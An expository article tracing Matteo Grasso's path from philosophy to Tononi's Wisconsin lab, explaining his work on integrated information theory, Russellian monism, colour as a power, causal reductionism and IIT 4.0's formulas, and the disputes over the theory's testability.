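# Matteo Grasso's path from philosophy to the Wisconsin Center for Sleep and Consciousness

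## Education in philosophy and the move to Madison

Matteo Grasso is a philosopher by training who works as a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in the research group of the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. The group develops integrated information theory (IIT), Tononi's theory that the causal structure of a physical system fully accounts for the experience it supports. Grasso has published, mostly with colleagues, on causation, the formulation of IIT, and why space and time feel as they do. Before moving to Madison, he earned degrees from three Italian universities and held a post at Oxford. He has continued to pursue the philosophical questions of those years in his scientific work.

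### Degrees, visits and posts

Grasso took a BA in philosophy at the University of Turin in 2010 and an MA in cognitive science at the University of Milan in 2012, both summa cum laude. He spent part of 2012 as an exchange student at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. From 2014 to 2017 he studied for a doctorate in philosophy at Roma Tre University in Rome, and also worked as a teaching assistant in bioethics, moral philosophy and neuroethics. Most of these dates come from Grasso (2018), *Curriculum Vitae et Studiorum*. The CV lists no doctoral supervisor, but it lists Mario De Caro, a professor at Roma Tre, as a referee and as co-author of a 2017 chapter on mental downward causation, the question of whether mental events can have physical effects.

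During the doctorate Grasso visited John Heil at Washington University in St Louis (2015) and Anna Marmodoro at Oxford (2015 and 2016). Both hosts work on the metaphysics of powers, which treats at least some properties as capacities to do something, such as a glass's capacity to break when struck. Grasso then held a post in Oxford's philosophy faculty in 2017–2018, listed as a research assistantship on the CV and as "Postdoctoral 2017" in the University of Wisconsin–Madison profile *Matteo Grasso, PhD*. In January 2018 Grasso and Marmodoro ran a two-day workshop in Oxford on structure, emergence and causation. By May of that year Grasso was a postdoctoral research scholar in Madison, and the current University of Wisconsin–Madison laboratory page lists Grasso as Scientist II.

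Grasso's early publications also cover animal consciousness and free will. He and Alessio Bucci wrote about sleep and dreaming in terms of predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its own sensory input.

### Work on the theory before the appointment

Grasso spoke publicly about IIT five years before joining Tononi's group. In February 2013, between the Milan degree and the doctorate, Grasso presented a paper on the theory's metaphysics at an online conference, with Jorge Morales of Columbia University as commentator. PhilEvents' *5th Online Consciousness Conference* lists the programme. David Chalmers, who named the "hard problem" of why physical processes come with experience at all, helped choose the contributed papers, according to the organiser's notice, *CO5 Program*.

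Grasso continued this theme in three talks in 2015. At a masterclass with Chalmers in Tübingen, he asked whether IIT could take a "double-aspect" form, in which information has both a physical and an experienced side. In Helsinki that June, he compared the double-aspect view with IIT. In a second Helsinki talk, he and Bucci tried to merge IIT with predictive processing in an account of the sleeping brain.

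That November New York University hosted a two-day workshop on the foundations of IIT, organised by Chalmers, Tononi and the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch. Scott Aaronson, one of the speakers, confirms this in a comment reproduced in the journalist John Horgan's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*. Horgan also described the discussion in Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?*. Towards the end, someone asked Tononi whether the theory was materialist or dualist, and he smiled and replied, "It is what it is." Grasso's CV lists a talk at the workshop, "IIT, Russellian Monism, and the Nature of the Inscrutables". According to the captions on Chalmers's page *From a workshop on the philosophical foundations of the Integrated Information Theory*, Larissa Albantakis and William Marshall were also there, and both later wrote papers with Grasso.

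That answer leaves most of the philosophical work undone. Grasso continued that work in a 2016 seminar talk at Oxford on how IIT treats subjects as wholes made of parts. At a conference in Tucson in April 2018, he argued that conscious subjects can combine.

No public account explains how the Madison appointment came about. The biography in *Integrated Information Theory*, the Pari Center's announcement of a 2024 talk, states only that Grasso joined the Tononi lab after the doctorate to contribute to the theory. Grasso's 2018 CV lists Tononi as a referee, but Grasso already held the post by then. The New York workshop came before the job, but any causal link between them is a guess.

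### The Center and integrated information theory

Tononi's group works in the Center for Sleep and Consciousness, part of the university's Department of Psychiatry. Grasso's CV lists Tononi as the Center's director. The Center distributes PyPhi, a program for the theory's calculations, and hosts *IIT Wiki* (Hendren et al., 2024), an online guide to the theory. Its website now also uses the name Cirelli-Tononi Lab, after Tononi and the sleep researcher Chiara Cirelli.

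Tononi first proposed IIT in 2004, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*. Most scientific theories of consciousness start from the brain and try to explain how it produces experience. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, instead start from the existence of experience and look for properties that every conceivable experience must have. They find five, which they call axioms. An experience exists for its own subject (intrinsicality). It is this particular experience (information). It is a single whole, so a person looking at a bedroom does not experience the left and right sides separately (integration). It has a border and contains nothing beyond it (exclusion). It also has a structure, as when one sees a hand, a book, and the hand lying on the book (composition).

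Each axiom has a matching postulate about the physical system. "Physical" here means having cause-effect power, the ability to be affected and to produce effects. An observer can test for this power by setting the system's parts to different states and watching what follows. A system that supports experience must have this power over itself. The power must select a specific state, belong to the system as a whole, belong to one definite set of units, and have an internal structure.

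The first four postulates identify a complex. The integrated information, φ, of a set of units, such as neurons, is how much of its power over itself the set loses when it is divided into parts. A set is a complex if it is maximally irreducible, meaning that no overlapping set has a higher φ.

The fifth postulate applies inside the complex. If a subset of its units has an irreducible cause and effect of its own, that cause and effect form a causal distinction. Where the causes and effects of distinctions overlap, there is a causal relation. All the distinctions and relations form the cause-effect structure, or Φ-structure.

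IIT's last step is to identify the experience with the structure, rather than treat it as something the structure produces. The structure's Φ value gives the quantity of consciousness, and its shape gives the quality, including details such as how a colour looks. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) present this identity as a conjecture, to be judged by how well it explains particular contents of experience.

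### Hidden natures or powers

This kind of identity raises the question Tononi was asked in New York. Grasso addressed it at length in *IIT vs. Russellian Monism* (2019), published in a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on IIT about a year after the move to Madison. The paper connects the two careers more directly than anything else Grasso has published, because it treats Tononi's theory as a competing position in an existing metaphysical debate.

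The debate starts from the conceivability argument, which Chalmers made famous. It involves a world that matches ours particle for particle, where the inhabitants talk, flinch and write about consciousness just as we do but feel nothing. According to the argument, if we can conceive of such a world without contradiction, then it is possible, and if it is possible, then the physical facts do not determine the facts about experience, and physicalism is false.

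Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, offers a reply. Physics describes an electron's charge by how it attracts, repels and responds to fields, but not what charge is apart from these roles. Russellian monists hold that an intrinsic nature must underlie the roles, and that this nature is consciousness or gives rise to it. These natures are the "inscrutables" in the title of Grasso's New York talk. On their view, someone who imagines our world without feeling has copied only the roles. A full duplicate would also have the same intrinsic natures, and therefore experience.

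Grasso's first response addressed the panpsychist version of Russellian monism, which holds that experience of some sort is present in basic matter. In *A "cognitivist" objection to Russellian monism's solution to the hard problem*, Grasso (2017) accepted that this version offers a solution to the hard problem but argued that it fails to explain human experience, in which feeling and cognition are closely linked. He argued that it violates two principles that Chalmers considers necessary for any naturalistic theory of consciousness. Structural coherence requires the structure of experience to match the structure of what the mind can take up and use. Organizational invariance requires two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation to have the same experiences.

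The appeal to organizational invariance is hard to reconcile with IIT, the theory Grasso now works on. Tononi and Boly hold that a present-day computer could be functionally equivalent to a human being, giving the same outputs for the same inputs, and still lack a human being's experience, because experience depends on the causal structure of the hardware. If violating organizational invariance is a fault in panpsychism, it is a fault in IIT too, so a defender of IIT has to reject the principle. Miguel Sebastián had presented a paper on the incompatibility of panpsychism and organizational invariance at the 2013 online conference, under a title that begins "What Panpsychists Should Reject".

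In 2019 Grasso raised a different objection, this time to categoricalism, the view that what a property is does not depend on what it does. In the mainstream version of Russellian monism that he discusses, the hidden natures are categorical in this sense. Grasso grants that this version defeats the conceivability argument. But if a nature has no essential tie to its role, a different nature could have played the same role. Two people with causally identical brains could then have different natures behind the same roles, so that one sees red where the other sees green, and no test or conversation could reveal the difference. A single person's colours could also swap every few minutes while memory, speech and behaviour carried on undisturbed. Grasso calls such cases "fickle qualia", where qualia are the felt qualities of experience. Russellian monism cannot exclude them, so in closing the gap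 between physics and experience it opens another between the role a nature plays and the way it feels.

A related objection holds that natures with only a contingent link to their roles make no difference to what happens, so consciousness would have no physical effects. Alter and Coleman reply in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation* that this argument is unsound because its contingency claim has two readings. Their reply concerns causal efficacy and does not obviously help with fickle qualia, where the problem is the mere possibility of a swap.

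Grasso takes IIT to entail pandispositionalism, the view that all properties are powers, because its basic notion is cause-effect power. On this reading, properties have no further natures that could be swapped while their powers stay the same. *Dispositional and categorical properties, and Russellian Monism* quotes Sungho Choi and Michael Fara's statement of the underlying idea, that properties P and Q are the same property if and only if they play the same theoretical role, meaning the same part in causes and laws. IIT also identifies experience with cause-effect structure, so a causal duplicate of a person, which has the same powers, must have the same structure and the same experience. This rules out both problem cases, the duplicate that feels nothing and the one that sees green where the person sees red. IIT does allow a machine that matches a person's behaviour with a different causal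 structure inside, but that is a much weaker sort of duplicate than the one in the conceivability argument.

The strength of this argument depends on IIT's identity between experience and cause-effect structure. A philosopher who finds the unfeeling duplicate conceivable will probably find a cause-effect structure without experience conceivable too, and will object that the identity is itself in dispute. Grasso accordingly claims only that IIT offers a promising way to account for the content of experience. His conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, since it favors IIT only over *categoricalist* Russellian monism. Someone who keeps the hidden natures but ties each of them necessarily to its role escapes the fickle-qualia objection. Heil's "powerful qualities", which are both qualitative and dispositional, are a step in that direction.

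Pandispositionalism has an old difficulty. If every property is only a capacity to bring about other capacities, it is hard to say what the capacities belong to, and this worry is a large part of what led people to posit hidden natures. IIT has a kind of answer, since we supposedly know the structure of powers from the inside, as experience, but it works only for someone who already accepts that experience is identical to that structure.

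Mørch raised a more specific problem in the same journal issue. Consciousness seems to be intrinsic, a matter of how a thing is in itself, but whether a system is a complex depends on whether some overlapping system has more integrated information. A conscious brain joined to a large enough network could therefore stop being a complex without any change within it. In *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, Mørch (2019) argues that almost every theory of consciousness faces a version of this trilemma, so the problem is not unique to IIT. It still matters for Grasso's argument, which relies heavily on cause-effect power being intrinsic. Mørch has also considered, in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, whether the two views might support each other.

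Tononi has since adopted the vocabulary of powers. He and Boly call the theory's metaphysics an "intrinsic powers ontology" and describe the universe as cause-effect power at every level. This is close to Grasso's 2019 reading, though there is no evidence that the phrase came from it. *Exploring Common Ground between Integrated Information Theory and Aristotelian Metaphysics*, another paper in the 2019 issue, also found causal powers in the theory. Tononi and Boly go further than an ordinary pandispositionalist would, holding that only conscious complexes genuinely exist and that tables and stars exist only relative to something else.

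### Colour as a power

The work with Marmodoro applies powers to a smaller question, whether colours belong to objects or to our experience of them. *The Power of Colour* (Marmodoro and Grasso 2020) argues that colours are powers of objects and manifest fully only when somebody sees them. The 2018 CV already lists the paper as forthcoming, so most of it must date from the Oxford period or soon after.

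Marmodoro and Grasso use a lemon as their example. In the dark, its power to look yellow is idle. In daylight with nobody about, the power reaches a first stage of manifestation. When someone whose visual system has the matching power to see yellow looks at the lemon, the two powers manifest together, and the lemon's yellow reaches its second and full stage. The same power can also take different "tracks". If two people with different visual systems see the lemon as different colours, the lemon does not need two properties, because one power can manifest differently with different partners. Marmodoro and Grasso can therefore accept the inverted spectrum, in which one person's colour experiences are a systematic swap of another's, and still call colour a real feature of things. The inversion is in the perceiver's powers, which help determine the outcome.

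They use the account against Heil, Grasso's former host in St Louis. Heil treats colours as "properties by courtesy", arrangements of more basic qualities, which they think leaves the connection between the lemon and the experience of yellow unexplained. Their own view also has a weakness. Its realism depends on the same power being at work at every stage and on every track, yet they concede that where one power ends and another begins is a pragmatic matter. A critic could count the lemon's look to one observer and its look to another as two powers, and the claim that both observers see the lemon's own colour would then need a new defence.

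Marmodoro and Grasso say little about the perceiver's side. They believe that experience can be explained in terms of the perceiver's powers, but they leave that account out for brevity. IIT is an account of that kind, but it does not fit neatly with theirs. For Tononi and Boly, a content of experience is part of the complex's own structure, whether an object triggers it or the subject imagines or dreams it, so someone can experience yellow in a dream without a lemon being present. IIT has also not yet explained yellow. Grasso and colleagues describe extending their method to colours and other such qualities as a proof of concept and an open research programme.

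## Causes beyond single neurons, with Larissa Albantakis

If an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects, IIT requires groups of neurons to be causes as well as single neurons. Each causal distinction belongs to some subset of a complex's units, and most subsets have more than one member. Many neuroscientists assume, however, that a group does nothing beyond what its members do. On that assumption, a Φ-structure would be only a list of single units with their causes and effects. Grasso worked on the problem with Larissa Albantakis, a colleague in Madison who had spent several years measuring causes in small simulated networks.

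In *Causal reductionism and causal structures* (2021), Grasso, Albantakis and colleagues use the term causal reductionism for the assumption that once we have listed the causes of every elementary part, no further causes remain. In neuroscience, it means that once we know why each neuron fired or stayed silent, we have nothing left to explain. They cite Francis Crick's *The Astonishing Hypothesis* as an explicit endorsement. They also cite the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argued that if physical causes are enough to bring an event about, a separate mental cause adds nothing.

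The other two authors are Jonathan Lang and Tononi. Grasso and Albantakis have asterisks beside their names in the Center's publication list. Asterisks usually mark equal contribution, but the list has no note explaining them.

### Predicting and causing

The paper's main criticism is that reductionists confuse causing something with predicting it. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), a later essay on free will by Tononi, Albantakis, Grasso and others, repeats the paper's simplest example, in which a single event sets off two identical chains of dominoes at the same time. An observer who sees the third domino fall in one chain can predict that the fourth will fall in both, but the third domino knocks over only the fourth domino in its own chain.

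Prediction and causation also differ when we combine parts. Someone who can predict the next state of neuron A and the next state of neuron B can therefore predict the next state of the pair AB. But A and B may each be a cause without the pair being a cause in its own right, or the pair may be a cause when neither neuron is. An XNOR gate, which switches on when its two inputs match, illustrates the second case. If the inputs are random, the output is equally likely to be on or off given one input, but the two inputs together determine it.

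According to this diagnosis, reductionists notice that predicting single neurons is enough to predict the whole brain, and then assume without argument that the causes of single neurons are the only causes.

### Three kinds of frog

The paper's main example is a simulated frog that catches small bugs on its left or right by jumping on them, and escapes a large predator, the "super-bug", by jumping over it. In *Integrated Information is not Causation*, Sánchez-Cañizares (2023) describes the example's three kinds of frog before criticising it.

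An F1 frog has two sensors and one central neuron. In a left F1 frog the neuron responds only to the left sensor, and in a right F1 frog only to the right one. An F2 frog has three sensors (left, centre and right) and two central neurons, CL and CR. An F3 frog adds a third central neuron, CC, for the super-bug. The central neurons that signal each animal are as follows.

| Frog | Left bug | Right bug | Super-bug |
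|---|---|---|---|
| Left F1 | CL | none | CL |
| Right F1 | none | CR | CR |
| F2 | CL | CR | CL and CR together |
| F3 | CL | CR | CC |

F2 and F3 frogs are equally good at catching bugs and escaping super-bugs. The F2 brain needs fewer neurons because two neurons firing together perform the function of a third.

If we trace causes one neuron at a time, an F3 frog leapt over the super-bug because the super-bug made CC fire, and CC set off the escape. In an F2 frog, the left side of the super-bug made CL fire, the right side made CR fire, and the two neurons activated the left and right muscles. The super-bug as a whole is not among these causes, although the F2 frog detected it and escaped just as the F3 frog did.

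The problem gets worse when a left F1 frog and a right F1 frog sit side by side. When a super-bug arrives, one jumps left, the other jumps right, and both survive by luck, since neither can detect a super-bug. Yet the neuron-by-neuron account is the same as for a single F2 frog, with CL firing because of something on the left and CR because of something on the right. Grasso and colleagues conclude that causal reductionists miss an obvious cause in the F2 frog, the pair CL–CR, and cannot distinguish an evolved escape mechanism from a coincidence.

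The argument in *Causal reductionism and causal structures* does not depend on whether the frogs are conscious. In a note, the paper leaves aside whether they are complexes and limits its argument to biological and functional terms. A reader can therefore reject IIT as a theory of consciousness and still accept the argument.

### Testing the pair

The test of whether CL–CR is a cause in its own right uses a method that Albantakis, William Marshall, Erik Hoel and Tononi published in 2019. According to the Center for Sleep and Consciousness' *Actual Causation* page, the method is a way to answer the question "what caused what?", for instance which features of an image led a classifier to misread it.

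The method splits a group into parts and measures what the split loses. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, give the formula for a close relative of the frog paper's measure, the integrated information of a group of units in state x:

φ(x) = min over {cause, effect} of [ max over Z of [ min over ψ of D( π(Z | x) ‖ π(Z | x) under ψ ) ] ]

Here Z is a set of units one step earlier (for a cause) or one step later (for an effect), and π(Z | x) gives the probabilities of Z's possible states, given x. A split ψ divides the group and Z into two parts and cuts the links between them. D measures how much the split changes the probabilities. For each Z, we use the split that changes them least. We then pick the Z with the highest value, once for causes and once for effects, and φ is the smaller of the two values. If φ is above zero, the group is an irreducible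 mechanism.

Albantakis and colleagues apply this to a simulated agent that catches or avoids falling blocks and has three inner nodes, A, B and C. If A is on, B will be on at the next step. If B is off, C will be on at the next step with a probability of 0.75. If A is on and B is off, both B and C will certainly be on at the next step. Splitting the pair so that A affects only B and B affects only C loses part of their joint effect, because the probability that C will be on falls from 1 to 0.75.

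The frog paper measures causal strength (α). According to *Only what exists can cause*, α is formally analogous to φ but is based on the causes and effects that actually occurred rather than the strongest potential ones. By this measure, CL–CR is irreducible in an F2 frog, with the super-bug as its cause and the escape as its effect, but the corresponding pair in two F1 frogs is reducible. Others can rerun the analysis with the network in PyPhi's *examples*.

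An F2 frog can score above zero only if its left and right pathways interact, for example by sharing the central sensor. If CL received input only from the left sensor and drove only the left muscle, and CR did the same on the right, the probabilities would divide into a left half and a right half, and splitting the pair would make no difference. Two F1 frogs are in this situation.

CL, CR and the pair CL–CR can all be mechanisms at once, as long as each has just one cause and one effect.

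Grasso and colleagues make a similar argument about scale. The states of all the relevant molecules are enough to predict what the neurons will do, but causal strength can still be highest at the level of neurons. For example, Albantakis and colleagues also built the 2020 agent's network out of 72 simple logic gates and found more integrated information among the nodes than among the gates. The gates accounted only for parts of an action, and the action as a whole had a cause only at the level of the nodes.

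### A reductionist with a wiring diagram

Javier Sánchez-Cañizares, of the University of Navarra, objects that the paper attacks a weak version of reductionism. A reductionist's basic inventory contains both the units and their actual interactions. An F2 frog's brain is therefore more than a loose heap of neurons, but it is nothing more than those neurons connected as they are. The XNOR gate doesn't count against reductionism either, because reductionists never claimed that each input has its own separate effect or that effects simply add up. Strictly, a reductionist would not stop at neurons, and would treat the frog itself as a convenient grouping of more basic things.

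This objection defeats the claim that reductionists cannot tell one F2 frog from two F1 frogs. The irreducibility test separates the two cases only because their wiring differs, and a reductionist can look at the wiring too. The claim holds only for someone who records which neurons fired and ignores how they connect. Some people may well do this. For example, an experimenter would be making this mistake if they searched an F2 frog for a super-bug neuron, found none and concluded that the frog could not detect super-bugs.

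The remaining dispute is whether CL–CR is a further cause or only a description of two neurons and their connections. Grasso and colleagues can reply that a wiring diagram does not show what caused what. Deciding which of the many possible combinations of neurons count as causes still requires a rule, and they have one. Sánchez-Cañizares can accept the rule as a useful way to describe the frog but deny that it reveals anything more. No experiment on the frogs would settle this, because both sides expect the same neurons to fire and the same jump to follow, whatever the experimenter changes. They disagree about whether making an irreducible difference is enough to be a cause.

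Sánchez-Cañizares's paper takes its title from the second objection. IIT treats integrated information and causal power as two aspects of the same thing, so we can ask whether the integration explains the wiring or the wiring explains the integration. A reductionist will say that the wiring explains the integration, and so will see integrated information as a sign of underlying causes rather than a cause itself.

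This objection is weaker against the frog paper than against IIT as a whole. The probabilities in the test describe what happens when someone sets the units to different states, so they reflect causation in the network, not just correlation. Sánchez-Cañizares allows in a note that information is secondary in the frog paper, but maintains that the analysis still depends on it. However, the test cannot show that the modeller chose the right units, and every value depends on that choice.

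Sánchez-Cañizares is not a reductionist either, and in the paper recommends "nested hylomorphism", a descendant of Aristotle's view that things are compounds of matter and form. In nested hylomorphism, a form at each level selects which of the possible processes at the level below takes place. That gives wholes a causal role of their own, but it is hard to see what experiment on a frog would reveal such a form.

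Grasso and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. The revised free-will essay, which cites work from 2025, restates the distinction between prediction and causation in much the same terms.

### From frogs to free will

Free will was part of this research from early on. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Measuring Causation* describes a project that Albantakis led from 2021 to 2023 and lists the frog paper among its results. The project starts from the familiar worry that my neurons, and not I, made me act, because neural events precede every action and in principle predict it.

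The Center's record of the resulting essay lists Tononi and four colleagues as authors, but not Grasso. The current version lists Grasso as fifth of six authors. Its first step, taken from the frog paper, is that even if someone could predict all of a person's actions from their neurons, it would not follow that the neurons caused them.

The second step is new and much more ambitious. The essay holds that only what exists in its own right, which in IIT means a complex, can properly cause anything. It adds that a unit can support only one such entity at a time, so when neurons in the back of the cortex form a conscious complex, they cannot also exist as separate neurons. A decision is part of the complex's cause-effect structure, so the decision causes the action and the neurons do not. This reverses Kim's argument that sufficient physical causes exclude mental ones, because here the conscious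 whole excludes its parts.

The essay compares two ways a hand might go up. In the first, a person decides to ask a question. The causal process begins in the complex that supports the decision and runs through the motor cortex and spinal cord to the muscles. In the second, the person is deeply asleep and a burst of activity in the spinal cord raises the hand. This process begins in many tiny, separate systems, so no conscious agent raised the hand. The authors also expect the first cause to be stronger, because the conditions for high causal strength resemble those for high Φ.

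Grasso had taken a different approach to free will in a 2015 essay criticizing "free won't", the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet's proposal that the brain begins preparing an action before we are aware of deciding, but that consciousness can still veto it. Grasso gives consciousness a larger role than Libet did, arguing that a conscious decision starts the action instead of merely allowing it.

The frog example gives this conclusion only limited support. In an F2 frog, the pair CL–CR is a cause *alongside* CL and CR, but in the essay the individual neurons are not causes at all. That further step requires IIT's claim that unconscious things exist only relative to an observer. The same claim implies that a rock rolling downhill into an empty car does not, strictly speaking, cause the damage, and the authors accept this. Someone who finds the frog example convincing but still thinks that rocks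 dent cars can accept the pair as an additional cause without denying that individual neurons are causes too.

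## The current version of the theory and the dispute over it

According to the free-will essay, only complexes can cause anything, so its argument depends on a reliable way of finding them. Grasso worked on the current method with William Marshall of Brock University in Canada and others from Tononi's group. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022), published in the journal Entropy in 2023, defined the integrated information of a whole system. Later that year, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) included the measure in a full restatement of the theory, which replaced the 2014 version.

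Grasso is the second of ten authors on the first paper. The contribution statement in its preprint credits Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi with the conception, Marshall with the first draft, and Grasso alone with formal analysis and visualization. It does not list Grasso under conception or methodology. The IIT 4.0 paper has sixteen authors. The first eight are in alphabetical order, with Grasso fourth, and each has a # mark next to their name. A note in the preprint, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), reads "These authors contributed equally to this work", which almost certainly explains the mark. The note is evidence that Grasso had an equal share in the work, but not of which parts Grasso did.

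Grasso, Albantakis and Andrew Haun also edited Entropy's collection of papers on advances in IIT. It includes Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023), *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism*.

### How to find a complex

The calculation starts from a table that gives, for each state an experimenter could set the units to, the probability of every state that could follow one step later. Units outside the candidate system count only as background conditions.

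A system in its current state s makes some next states more likely than others. To find the effect that the system specifies, we score every possible next state e:

ii(e) = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

Here p(e | s) is the probability that e follows s, and p(e) is the probability of e averaged equally over all starting states. The logarithm measures how far s raises the probability of e above chance. The factor in front lowers the score when the probability is spread over many outcomes. The state with the highest score is the effect state, and a matching score for earlier states identifies the cause state, c.

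Suppose four on-off units follow fixed rules, and each of their 16 joint states leads to a different next state. The current state then determines the next with certainty, and the system's score is 1 × log₂ 16 = 4. If one unit becomes noisy and follows its rule only 60% of the time, the score drops by about half, to 0.6 × log₂ 9.6, or just under 2.

The next step, as with the frog's pair of neurons, is to divide the system and measure what it loses. A division, θ, can have more than two parts, and each connection that it cuts carries random noise instead of a signal. The losses on the effect side and the cause side are:

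φₑ(θ) = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p_θ(e | s) ]

φ_c(θ) = q(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / p_θ(s | c) ]

Here e and c are the states already chosen, and p_θ is a probability after the cut. The term p(s | c) is the probability that s follows c, and q(c | s) is the probability that c came just before s, if all earlier states were equally likely to begin with. If a cut raises a probability, the loss counts as zero. Again, only the smaller of the two losses counts.

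We then look for the division that makes the least difference. Cutting many connections usually causes a larger loss than cutting a few, so we divide each loss by the number of possible connections the cut severs and choose the division with the lowest result. The system's φ is the loss at that division before this adjustment. A cut can also sever connections in only one direction, so if a part receives signals but sends none back, cutting its outputs makes no difference, and any system that includes it has a φ of zero.

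One example in Marshall and colleagues is a ring of four units, A, B, C and D, all off. Each unit gets 0.4 of its input from the unit behind it, 0.3 from the unit ahead, 0.2 from itself and 0.1 from the unit opposite. Each unit takes the state of the weighted majority of its inputs, with some noise. The cause state and the effect state are both "all off".

Each unit stays off with a probability of 0.95, so all four stay off with a probability of 0.82. The least damaging division separates A and B from C and D in both directions, which lowers that probability to 0.38. The logarithm of 0.82/0.38 is about 1.1. On the effect side, we multiply this logarithm by 0.82 and get about 0.9. On the cause side, we multiply it by 0.31, because several other states could also have led to "all off", and get 0.34. The system's φ is the smaller value, 0.34. In another four-unit system, where D has only weak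 connections to the other three, φ is 0.06.

Finally, we compare overlapping systems. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, the trio has a φ of 0.13, one pair has 0.17, and one member of that pair has 0.04 by itself. The pair has the highest φ, so it is the complex, even though the trio is integrated too. We then set the pair's units aside and search the rest. When Marshall and colleagues searched a network of eight units this way, they found three complexes: a single unit with a strong connection to itself (φ = 0.49), a ring of five (0.12) and a pair (0.06).

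A high φ does not guarantee a high Φ, the theory's measure of the quantity of consciousness. Six units in a circle, each copying the one before it, form a complex with a φ of 1.74. Its Φ is only 7.65, because no group of units has an irreducible cause and effect of its own. Six units with more varied, overlapping connections reach a Φ of 11,452, from 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations. Albantakis and colleagues see a similar contrast between the back of the cortex, which is a dense lattice of specialised units, and the cerebellum, which consists of many separate modules. The cerebellum does not contribute to consciousness, although it has several times more neurons than the cortex.

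### Why nobody can do this for a brain

These examples have at most eight units because the work of analyzing a system grows at least exponentially with its number of units. A system of n on-off units has 2ⁿ states, and an experimenter would have to set it to each one and record what follows. It also contains 2ⁿ − 1 candidate systems, and the number of divisions to search grows quickly with the size of the candidate. A system of 300 neurons contains more candidate systems than there are atoms in the observable universe. A complex of n units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions and 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations.

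The search cannot stop at neurons either, because IIT requires comparing units of every size and timescale. In *Intrinsic units*, a paper Grasso did not co-author, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) worked out how to include coarser units, such as groups of neurons.

Some shortcuts exist, such as a formula that gives the number of relations and their total integrated information once the distinctions are known. But nobody can measure φ in a person, so experiments have to use a substitute.

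The definition could also change. Marshall and colleagues hold the background units at their current state throughout, while Albantakis and colleagues use the probabilities of the units' past states when looking for causes. The IIT 4.0 paper lists the treatment of the background, and of ties between systems, among the choices open to revision. It also notes that the assumption of discrete, smallest units might conflict with physics.

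### The 2022 commentary

Björn Merker, Kenneth Williford and David Rudrauf argued in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that IIT rests on a mistaken identity. In their view, Φ measures how effectively a network spreads information through itself. Power grids, gene-regulation networks and social networks do this as well as brains, and the three critics object that IIT implies these are conscious too.

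Tononi, Grasso and six colleagues replied in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured* (2022) that a cause-effect structure has nothing to do with information transfer, and that IIT predicts consciousness only in certain physical systems.

The formula supports their first point. φ belongs to a system in a single state and depends on what would happen if someone changed that state, so a network can have a high φ while it transmits nothing. Their second point is weaker because, although a power grid may well break up into many small complexes, IIT still counts these as complexes. The single unit with a φ of 0.49 is one, and Albantakis and colleagues call complexes of this kind "monads". Tononi and Boly describe the tiny complexes outside the brain's main one as "ontological dust" that would not be conscious in any meaningful way. By the theory's own measure, however, these complexes have a very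 small but nonzero Φ, so anyone who thinks it absurd to credit a single unit with any experience will still object.

### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium tested IIT against global workspace theory, which holds that we become conscious of something when a network including the prefrontal cortex broadcasts it across the brain. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment, and the consortium registered the conflicting predictions in advance.

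Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and pressed a button whenever a chosen target appeared.

| Question | IIT predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
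|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | At the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas revealed the kind of picture, but the prefrontal cortex revealed little about details such as orientation |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, and the second burst was mostly missing |
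| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, but some between frontal and visual areas |

The consortium presented its first results in June 2023 and published the full paper in *Nature* in April 2025. Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch are among the authors, but Grasso is not.

The failed prediction probably hurts IIT more than the successful ones help it. Any theory that places visual experience in the visual cortex could accept that activity there lasts as long as the picture. Lasting synchrony was the experiment's closest test of integration, and it did not appear. But synchrony is only a correlation between recordings, while φ depends on how neurons would respond to interventions, so a lack of synchrony does not show that φ was low.

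### The charge of pseudoscience

Some press reports on the June 2023 results presented IIT as a leading and well-tested theory. That September, 124 researchers called IIT pseudoscience in an open letter. They objected that the experiment had tested some predictions by IIT's supporters but not the theory's core. They also worried that the theory would influence public decisions, such as those about coma patients, abortion and research on lab-grown brain tissue.

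A large group of critics made the case at greater length in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (*Nature Neuroscience*, March 2025), arguing that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. This is a serious problem for the identity between experience and cause-effect structure. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people report or do, but under IIT, two systems can behave identically while only one has a rich cause-effect structure. No report could then show that IIT is right about the difference. A person can also accept all the evidence about the back of the cortex and still reject the identity.

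Grasso co-signed the reply by Tononi and colleagues, *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, which appeared in the same issue. They see the dispute as a clash between a paradigm that assumes consciousness consists in functions or computations, which they attribute to their critics, and IIT, which starts from experience itself. They argue that a theory that explains only what conscious beings do has explained a substitute for consciousness. This is a fair reply to critics who take functionalism for granted, but the objection about testing does not require functionalism, because a critic who is undecided about what consciousness is can still ask how anyone would discover that IIT was wrong.

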